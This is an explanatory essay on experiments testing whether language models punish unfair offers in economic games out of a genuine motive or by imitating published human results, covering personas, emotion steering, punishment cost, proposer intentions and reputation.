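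A selfish persona can give a responder a reason to accept a low offer in one version of the game and reject it in another. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 games in which six models played greedy, fair or selfless proposers and responders. The players had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide $10, and got nothing if they failed. A greedy responder therefore had a reason to refuse $2 and hold out for more, whereas in a single-round game it should take the $2. These early rejections are bargaining and don't count as costly punishment. Every player was given one of the three personas, so the results don't show how far a persona moved a model from its default behavior.

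Some choices don't fit the assigned personas. When Llama 3.3 played a greedy responder without reasoning first, it accepted $1 from greedy proposers in the first round but refused every offer from selfless ones. The selfless proposers had probably offered it the whole $10, since they didn't know which type of responder they faced and had opened with $10 against selfless ones. Llama may have confused its own share with the proposer's. When Yadav and colleagues had it reflect on its own beliefs and goals first, it accepted the $10 immediately. Unless researchers include a question to check that the model understands who gets what, they could mistake such an error for a strong objection to unequal splits.

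### Making a model sad or disgusted

Emotion prompts keep the player the same but change the player's mood. Psychologists have found that sad people reject unfair offers more often than people in a neutral mood, and that disgust also increases rejections. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these emotions have the same effects in models, using two methods to induce them.

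In the first, the prompt told the model to pretend to feel an emotion and listed thoughts that go with it. In the second, the researchers changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They used text labelled by emotion to find a direction in these activations that corresponds to, say, sadness, and added it while the model was writing:

new activation = old activation + β × emotion direction

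The direction has a length of 1, so β sets the strength of the change. The prompt doesn't mention the emotion at all.

Prompting for an emotion and adding it to the model's activations led to quite different reasoning. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose between $20 and $30, the model with an anger prompt reasoned that an angry person might be too upset to care and answered "Indifferent". With anger added to its activations, it chose the $30. In a series of gambles, a fear prompt made the smaller Qwen3-4B refuse almost every bet, however good. Adding fear to its activations made it more cautious, but its choices still depended on the expected winnings.

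The models played the responder in the ultimatum game, with totals from $5 to $15 and every whole-dollar offer below half the total. Sadness and disgust raised the rejection rate in most models, as they do in people, but in the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 the effects were weaker or in the wrong direction. Tak and colleagues describe this result for prompts and activation changes together. They suggest it may be so consistent because the game is widely studied and summaries of its emotion effects are common in training data.

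That explanation fits the prompts well, since a model told it is sad may have learned that sad responders reject more offers. It fits the activation changes less well, because the prompt doesn't indicate which finding to reproduce. But changing the activations doesn't rule out imitation, because the added direction comes from text that expresses sadness and may lead the model to write and choose as a sad person would. In further tests on gambles, Tak and colleagues changed the activations only while the model was reasoning, not while it wrote its answer. The effects were broadly similar, which suggests that much of the influence passed through the model's emotional reasoning.

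The models did not reproduce every published emotion effect. For example, angry people recommend less public assistance for those in hardship, but anger often made the models recommend more. This finding may be less common in the training data than the ultimatum results, or "anger" in a model may be closer to moral outrage. A sharper test would induce sadness in a disguised game such as the delivery-slot story. If sadness still increased refusals, recall of ultimatum experiments would be a less likely explanation, although the model could still associate sadness with refusal in general.

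*Outraged AI* (2025) measures emotions instead of inducing them. Over 60 rounds, a model watches one player divide money with another, reports its emotions, decides whether to punish, and then reports its emotions again. Even if models report anger when they punish, the anger may not cause the punishment, since a model could have learned from stories to produce the two together.

### The assistant as a default character

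The prompt without a persona is not a neutral baseline for these comparisons, because instruction tuning and reinforcement learning have already taught a chat model to play the Assistant, the character that Marks and colleagues describe. This character appeared when Tak and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the choice between $20 and $30 without inducing any emotion. The model's reasoning included the point that an AI has no personal preferences and can't receive money, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but the model then chose the $30. A model given no persona may therefore be closer to the "AI system" in the table of openings than to an unbiased player.

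Leaving out the words "You are a helpful assistant" probably doesn't remove this character. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight chat models in the dictator game with different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. They ran each of ten neutral wordings of the task ten times. An empty system prompt and several very short ones, including "You are a helpful assistant", gave similar results in nearly every model. Some longer prompts from commercial chatbots had more effect. DeepSeek's prompt made four of the models more generous, while Claude's made no significant difference.

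Most of the models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. Since the game has no punishment, these results concern only generosity. They also show that some default characters are much more stable than others. DeepSeek and Claude hardly moved from an equal split when the wording, the sum or the currency changed. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

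A strong persona effect suggests that the model's default character is only one among many. That character could still have consistent aims while it is active, even if a prompt can easily replace it.

Suppose a model without a persona rejects $2 out of $10 in 68 to 72% of trials, depending on which of ten neutral wordings the researcher uses. A fair persona raises the rate to 95% and a selfish one lowers it to 10%. The model can therefore play very different people, but its default rate varies by only 4 percentage points across wordings. Because the default is this stable, it makes sense to test whether a motive produces it. If the default rate had ranged from 20 to 90% across wordings, there would be little reason to attribute it to any motive, however the personas behaved.

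One might object that a person who plays a miser still has her own feelings, while nothing of the Assistant may remain when the model plays someone else. If so, the model has no motive that persists through every role, but the Assistant may still have a motive of its own.

Comparing a chat model with its base model can help show where the chat model's default choices come from. The persona studies mostly tested finished chat models, so they can't separate what the Assistant learned in later training from what the base model had already learned. A base model only continues text, so the researcher could give both models an unfinished story like the one Aher and colleagues used, which ends with "Ms. Huang decides to". The chat model should also play the game in an ordinary conversation, because in the story it is writing about someone else.

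If both models reject the $2 in 60% of the stories but the chat model rejects it in only 10% of conversations, later training has probably given the Assistant a different response without removing the model's ability to predict how people behave. If the chat model also rejects it in 60% of conversations, its choices may come directly from the text it was first trained on. If instead both models reject it in 10% of the stories and the chat model rejects it in 60% of conversations, later training probably added the punishing or made it much stronger, and imitation of ordinary people would be a less convincing explanation.

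## Testing whether punishment responds to its cost, its effect and past treatment

Comparing a chat model with its base model can show when in training the punishing appeared, but not its purpose. To test for a purpose, an experimenter can keep the story and players the same and change what punishment costs or what it does. Because the game is still recognisable, a model following a script would probably give the same answer, while a model with a motive should respond to the change. These tests bear most directly on motive because the working definition requires punishment to depend on its cost and on whether it achieves anything.

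### One player, two games, one price

Suppose a partner has more tokens than the model, and the model can pay 1 token to remove 3 from the partner, narrowing the gap by 2. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, where α is the dislike of being behind, the narrower gap is worth 2α. An inequity-averse player therefore punishes if α is above 0.5, because the benefit then exceeds the 1-token cost. Unlike the lone contributor in the four-player example, this player has no other contributors to fall behind.

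If 1 token removes only 1 token from the other player, both lose the same amount and the gap between them stays the same, so an inequity-averse player stops punishing, however large her α. A spiteful player puts weight σ on the other's loss, so she gains σ for each token she spends and keeps punishing if σ is above 1.

More generally, let *p* be the price of removing one token. As long as the partner stays richer:

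- an inequity-averse player punishes if α(1 − p) > p, so she stops at a price of α / (1 + α);
- a spiteful player punishes if σ > p, so she stops at a price of σ.

Both formulas also use this stopping price to predict the smallest share a player will accept in the ultimatum game. If she stops punishing at price *p*, that share should be p / (1 + p), whether she is motivated by inequity aversion or spite. For example, someone who will pay up to 50 cents to destroy a richer partner's dollar should reject offers below a third of the total. The two motives predict different behavior when the partner is no richer than she is, because only a spiteful player would then pay to punish.

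Li and Shirado tested the same ten models in both games, so we can check whether a model will pay the same price to punish in each. In their game with a partner who gave nothing back, removing 30 points cost 6, or 0.2 per point removed. Rejecting an offer of 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%, costs the same per point, so a model should punish if its minimum acceptable offer is above that. Seven of the ten models behaved as predicted. GPT-4o and o1 had low minimums and rarely punished, while both Claude versions, both Qwen versions and DeepSeek-R1 had higher minimums and usually punished. But both Gemini models and DeepSeek-V3 would accept 10% or less and still punished in 74 to 100% of trials.

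Getting seven out of ten right is also less impressive than it sounds, because guessing that every model would usually punish would have got eight right. For the three models that didn't fit, a dislike of unequal payoffs can't explain both sets of choices. Those models may still have had a motive, such as anger at the partner for letting them down, which the formulas leave out.

### What people will pay

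In *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, Anderson and Putterman (2003) asked whether people consider the price when they punish. Someone might be so angry at a free rider that she punishes regardless of the price, or she might treat punishment like an ordinary good and buy less of it when it is expensive.

In the experiment, 216 students played five rounds of a public goods game in groups of three. No two students met more than once, so nobody could gain by punishing a free rider to make them contribute more later. In each round, the computer gave each player a random price, hidden from the others, for removing one dollar from another player. The table shows the average reductions players bought next to the two-player thresholds. The threshold for α would be higher in a group of three.

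| Price of removing $1 | Inequity aversion punishes if | Spite punishes if | Dollars removed per group member |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | α > 0 | σ > 0 | More than 3 |
| $0.05 | α > 0.05 | σ > 0.05 | 1.95 |
| $0.10 | α > 0.11 | σ > 0.10 | 1.62 |
| $0.60 | α > 1.5 | σ > 0.60 | 0.49 |
| $1.20 | Never | σ > 1.20 | 0.38 |

People punish less as punishment gets more expensive, but some still punish when it costs them more than it costs the target. Inequity aversion can't explain this punishment, because it widens the payoff gap. General spite is also a poor explanation, because a player with σ above 1 would reject an equal split in the ultimatum game, and people almost never do that. The students mostly punished free riders even when punishing cost them nothing, so they probably wanted particular people who had behaved badly to take a loss.

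Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, came to a similar view by varying whether punishment could reduce the difference in payoffs. When it could, cooperators punished defectors, and defectors also punished cooperators quite heavily. When it could not, defectors no longer punished cooperators, while cooperators spent even more on punishing. Falk and colleagues conclude that retaliation, the desire to harm people who acted unfairly, is the most important motive behind fairness-driven sanctions. They call the defectors' punishment spiteful, but since it stopped when it could not change the payoff gap, it looks more like a wish to get ahead than spite as defined here.

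### Models that hardly notice the price

Most model studies fix the price of punishment. Each point spent removes 5 in Li and Shirado's games and 3 in the public goods game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran. *Outraged AI* varies the price. In each of its 60 rounds, one player divides 30 points with another, keeping between 15 and 20. An observer with 10 points can reduce the divider's earnings to zero, at a price that varies from 0 to 9 points. The researchers compared 1,017 people with four models, each of which played once for each person, using a persona based on that person.

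The human participants punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the cost rose. The models punished far more often, and their rate jumped between a 15–15 split and a 16–14 split, then stayed high for more unequal splits. The study also measured how strongly cost affected the choice to punish, with negative numbers meaning that cost discouraged it. People scored −0.29, o3-mini −0.23, DeepSeek-R1 −0.18 and DeepSeek-V3 −0.09. GPT-3.5 scored +0.14, so it punished more when punishing cost more.

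A single player in the Fehr–Schmidt formula also stops punishing abruptly when the price gets too high, so an abrupt jump alone doesn't show that a model is following a script. But a thousand different personas should stop at different prices, so their average punishment should fall gradually as the price rises, as it did for people.

The payoffs also make it hard to say what the models were trying to achieve. Punishing a 16–14 split leaves the two players with 0 and 14, so the gap between them grows from 2 to 14. Even punishing a 20–10 split leaves them with 0 and 10, so the gap stays at 10. No punishment in this game makes those two players more equal. The observer may still want to stop being poorer than the divider, but that motive would be about as strong at 15–15, where the models seldom punished. A rule that any unequal split deserves punishment fits better, and the paper describes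 the behavior similarly.

The personas probably contributed as well, since each contained a score for how strongly the person reacts to witnessing injustice.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, used nearly the same game with five models and 54 people. DeepSeek-V3 again punished unequal splits almost regardless of cost, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 rarely punished anyone. Zhou and colleagues found that the GPT models, including GPT-3.5, were closest to people. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-3.5's reversed response to cost in *Outraged AI*. The two papers share two researchers and a design, so the disagreement suggests that GPT-3.5's response to cost depends on details of the prompt.

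None of these models clearly passes the test. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 come closest, since they punish less when punishing costs more, though their response is weaker than people's. This is some evidence that they take cost into account. It reveals little about their aim in punishing, because the punishment always had the same effect.

### Rejecting when it achieves nothing

In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer loses their own share, but the proposer keeps theirs. *The Private Rejection of Unfair Offers and Emotional Commitment* (Yamagishi et al., 2009) found that 30 to 40% of people still rejected unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. The rate was similar when the proposer never learned of the rejection, so these people weren't sending the proposer a message either.

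About half of human rejections therefore seem to depend on hurting the proposer. A model that rejected 65% of unfair offers in the ordinary game and 35% in the private impunity game would closely match people. Under the working definition, only the 30-point difference would count towards a motive to punish.

A test can easily lose the punishment when a model writes the games. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) used text-davinci-002, an OpenAI GPT-3 model, to invent everyday versions of the ultimatum game. The researchers let the proposer keep her share after a rejection because they found it extremely difficult to generate a convincing reason for her to lose it. Rejecting an offer in these stories can therefore express protest without punishing the proposer, so researchers shouldn't pool the results with those from ordinary ultimatum games.

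### Saying it in words

If people reject offers partly to express anger, giving them another way to express it should reduce rejections. Xiao and Houser tested this in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior* (2005) by letting some responders send the proposer a written message along with their decision. Of the responders offered 20% or less of the money, 60% rejected the offer when they could not write and 32% when they could.

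*Outraged AI* found that models and people who rated their emotions before deciding punished more than those who did not. This looks like the opposite of Xiao and Houser's result. But the ratings went to the experimenter, so they could not replace punishment the way Xiao and Houser's messages to the person who had made the offer could.

The paper's result doesn't prove its claim that the link between emotion and punishment was not simply inherited from training text. A model that has just reported a strongly negative emotion may then imitate the angry people in that text, who often retaliate. The researchers also included a condition with a maths question in place of the emotion rating, but the main text reports its result only for people, so we can't rule out that answering any question first would have affected the models.

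A better test would combine the two designs. A model could write about the offer to the proposer, write the same words to the experimenter, or write nothing. If the model rejects offers to protest, only the message to the proposer should reduce rejections. If angry words simply make angry choices more likely, both messages should increase rejections.

### What else could the proposer have done?

A low offer is more insulting when the proposer could easily have made a fair one. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher gave responders the same offer, 2 points out of 10, in four games that differed only in the proposer's alternative.

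| What the proposer could have offered instead | Responders who rejected 2 out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 5 out of 10 | 44% |
| 8 out of 10 | 27% |
| Nothing else | 18% |
| 0 out of 10 | 9% |

In every row, accepting gives the players 2 and 8, and rejecting gives them nothing. Inequity aversion and spite depend only on those payoffs, so neither can explain why rejections fall from 44% to 9%. Responders were judging the proposer's choice. The 18% rejection rate when the proposer had no choice is a rough measure of how much the outcome matters by itself.

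This test suits language models particularly well because it changes only one number in the prompt, and that number has no effect on what the model can earn. A model that retrieves "most people reject 20%" should reject equally often in all four games. If a model punishes unkind intentions, its rejection rates should follow the order in the table. The experimenter should also include a version in which a lottery picks the offer, since a model may react to a 5–5 split in the prompt by comparing the numbers, without considering who chose the offer.

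### When nobody will know

Someone may also punish to look tough or trustworthy. To remove that reason, the experimenter has to make punishment private and put it in the final round, so that nobody can learn who punished and the punisher can't benefit from it in a later round.

People pass this test quite well. Anderson and Putterman found no significant difference between punishment in the last round and in earlier ones after controlling for price and contributions. In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) kept punishments hidden until the end of the session, and people still punished.

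In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) tested whether GPT-4o punishes selfishness more often when a future partner will know about it. The model watched a player keep all of $10 instead of sharing it, and could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. It then played a second game with a new partner. The model punished in 64.8% of cases when the new partner would know whether it had done so, and in 48.9% when the partner would not. Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point difference to concern for reputation, and the remaining punishment to an intrinsic wish to enforce fairness.

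The drop is good evidence that GPT-4o uses information about who is watching, at least when the prompt states it openly. The remaining punishment is much weaker evidence of an intrinsic wish to punish, because a model following a script for punishing selfish people would also punish in private. The agents also had personas, and each first answered a question about its approach to fairness versus maximising its own payoff. Without personas, the agents punished every time, so an audience could not increase their punishment. The test therefore works only when something else lowers the rate.

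### Punishment in the Qwen 2.5 models

A motive to retaliate should also depend on how others have treated the player. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, by Teo (2026), who also proposed certifying games as new, is the most detailed attempt to test this on models. Teo had six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 play the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues used, with and without the punishment stage. Punishment cost the same as in their study and was anonymous.

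The targeting slope in the table is the change in punishment a player receives for each extra token it contributes. A positive slope means that players who contribute more are punished more. The retaliation figure is the correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment it handed out in the next.

| Parameters | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Targeting slope | Retaliation |
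|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

The punishment stage lowered the models' final contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas it raised people's by about 12, from 3.0 to 15.2. Three of the models punished generous players more than free riders, the largest punished free riders more, and the other two showed hardly any pattern. None of the models seemed to retaliate.

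This looks like strong evidence against a motive to punish free riders, at least in the smaller models, but the prompts in Teo's appendix make the comparison with people doubtful. None of the contribution prompts mentions that a punishment stage will follow. Fehr and Gächter's participants knew about it, and their contributions jumped before anyone had punished them. If the models received only the printed prompts, they had no information about punishment in the first round, and lower earnings were the only sign of it later.

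The retaliation test has a similar problem. The printed punishment prompt lists what each player contributed in the current round and nothing about earlier rounds. A model can't retaliate for punishment that its prompt doesn't mention, whatever its motives, so we should expect correlations near zero.

Teo also changed the name of the sanction while keeping its cost and effect the same. He called it a deduction, a fee, points or punishment, and no label consistently raised or lowered contributions across model sizes. He concludes that the sanction's economic cost, rather than the connotations of the word, reduced cooperation. His figures don't support this very well, because the cost never varied and the labels clearly affected contributions, though their tone doesn't explain the order. The 14-billion model ended at 10.70 tokens with "punishment" and 5.92 with "points", a larger difference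 than the punishment stage made in any row of the table. The 7-billion model contributed slightly more with "fees" than with no sanctions at all. If the models punished from a motive, it should hold across changes of wording.

Another test varied what the prompt said about the game's length. The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another than when the game had ten rounds. When the prompt announced the final round, the model still contributed its usual amount at four of the five randomness settings. Teo takes this to mean that the model recognises the type of game but doesn't reason backward from its end.

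This test measured contributions, not punishment, but it affects the test for reputation. If a model doesn't treat the last round differently when it decides what to contribute, then punishment in the last round can't show that the model punishes without considering future rounds. The experimenter should first check that the model understands that no more rounds follow.

Teo's paper is a working draft by a single independent researcher and covers one older family of models. He warns that the targeting slopes are unstable and need replication. In the 7-billion model, for instance, the slope was −0.54 in the first round and 0.54 over all rounds. His program also counted answers it could not read as zero punishment, so the models may have punished more than he reports. He expects this to have little effect on the slopes and correlations, but random false zeros pull a correlation towards zero,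 and the correlation he found for retaliation was near zero.

### Imitating the sensitivities as well

A future model might punish less at higher prices, less when the proposer had no choice, and no less in private, just as a motive predicts. It could still be imitating people, because these human results are all published. Anderson and Putterman's demand curve has been available for more than twenty years, and economics textbooks teach that people buy less of a thing when its price rises. Tak and colleagues already suspect that models learned the effects of sadness and disgust from published work.

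The sceptic is right that no single published effect can show whether a model is imitating or has a motive. However, the results so far suggest that sensitivity to cost, effect and past treatment is harder to copy than a rejection rate. *Outraged AI* tested models that had very probably been trained on text saying that cost discourages punishment, and one of them still got the direction wrong. This is only modest reassurance, since a later model may get it right simply by having learned the literature better.

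Combining conditions makes it much harder for a model to copy human results, because experimenters have mostly varied price, intention and audience one at a time. Four prices, a partner who is richer or equally rich, a fair alternative or none, and a public or private choice make 32 combinations, and published human results cover only a few of them. An experimenter can use a handful of the 32 to estimate the price at which a model stops punishing, then predict what it will do in the rest.

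Suppose a model pays 0.5 tokens to remove one token from a richer partner but refuses to pay 0.6. Its stopping price is therefore between 0.5 and 0.6, and we can use the formulas to predict its choices in new conditions.

| New condition | Inequity aversion | Spite | Copying published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | Rejects below 33–38% | Rejects below 33–38% | Rejects below 20–30% |
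| Equally rich partner, price 0.4 | Doesn't pay | Pays | Probably doesn't pay |
| Richer partner who had no choice, price 0.4 | Pays | Pays | Pays less often |
| Richer partner, price 1.2 | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Sometimes pays |

The experimenter should publicly register these predictions, the number of trials and the wordings before running the model. Otherwise, anyone can choose an α afterwards that fits the results. With 200 independent trials in a condition, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points, so the experimenter should also register how large a gap between the predicted and observed rates would count against each explanation.

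A model that predicts people very well might still get the new combinations right by working out what people would do. The experimenter therefore needs people to play them too, and should focus on the conditions where the human results and the cost at which the model stops punishing predict different choices. If the model's choices there fit its own stopping point across different wordings, copying people is a poor explanation. If they follow the human average instead, the model is probably forecasting what people would do.
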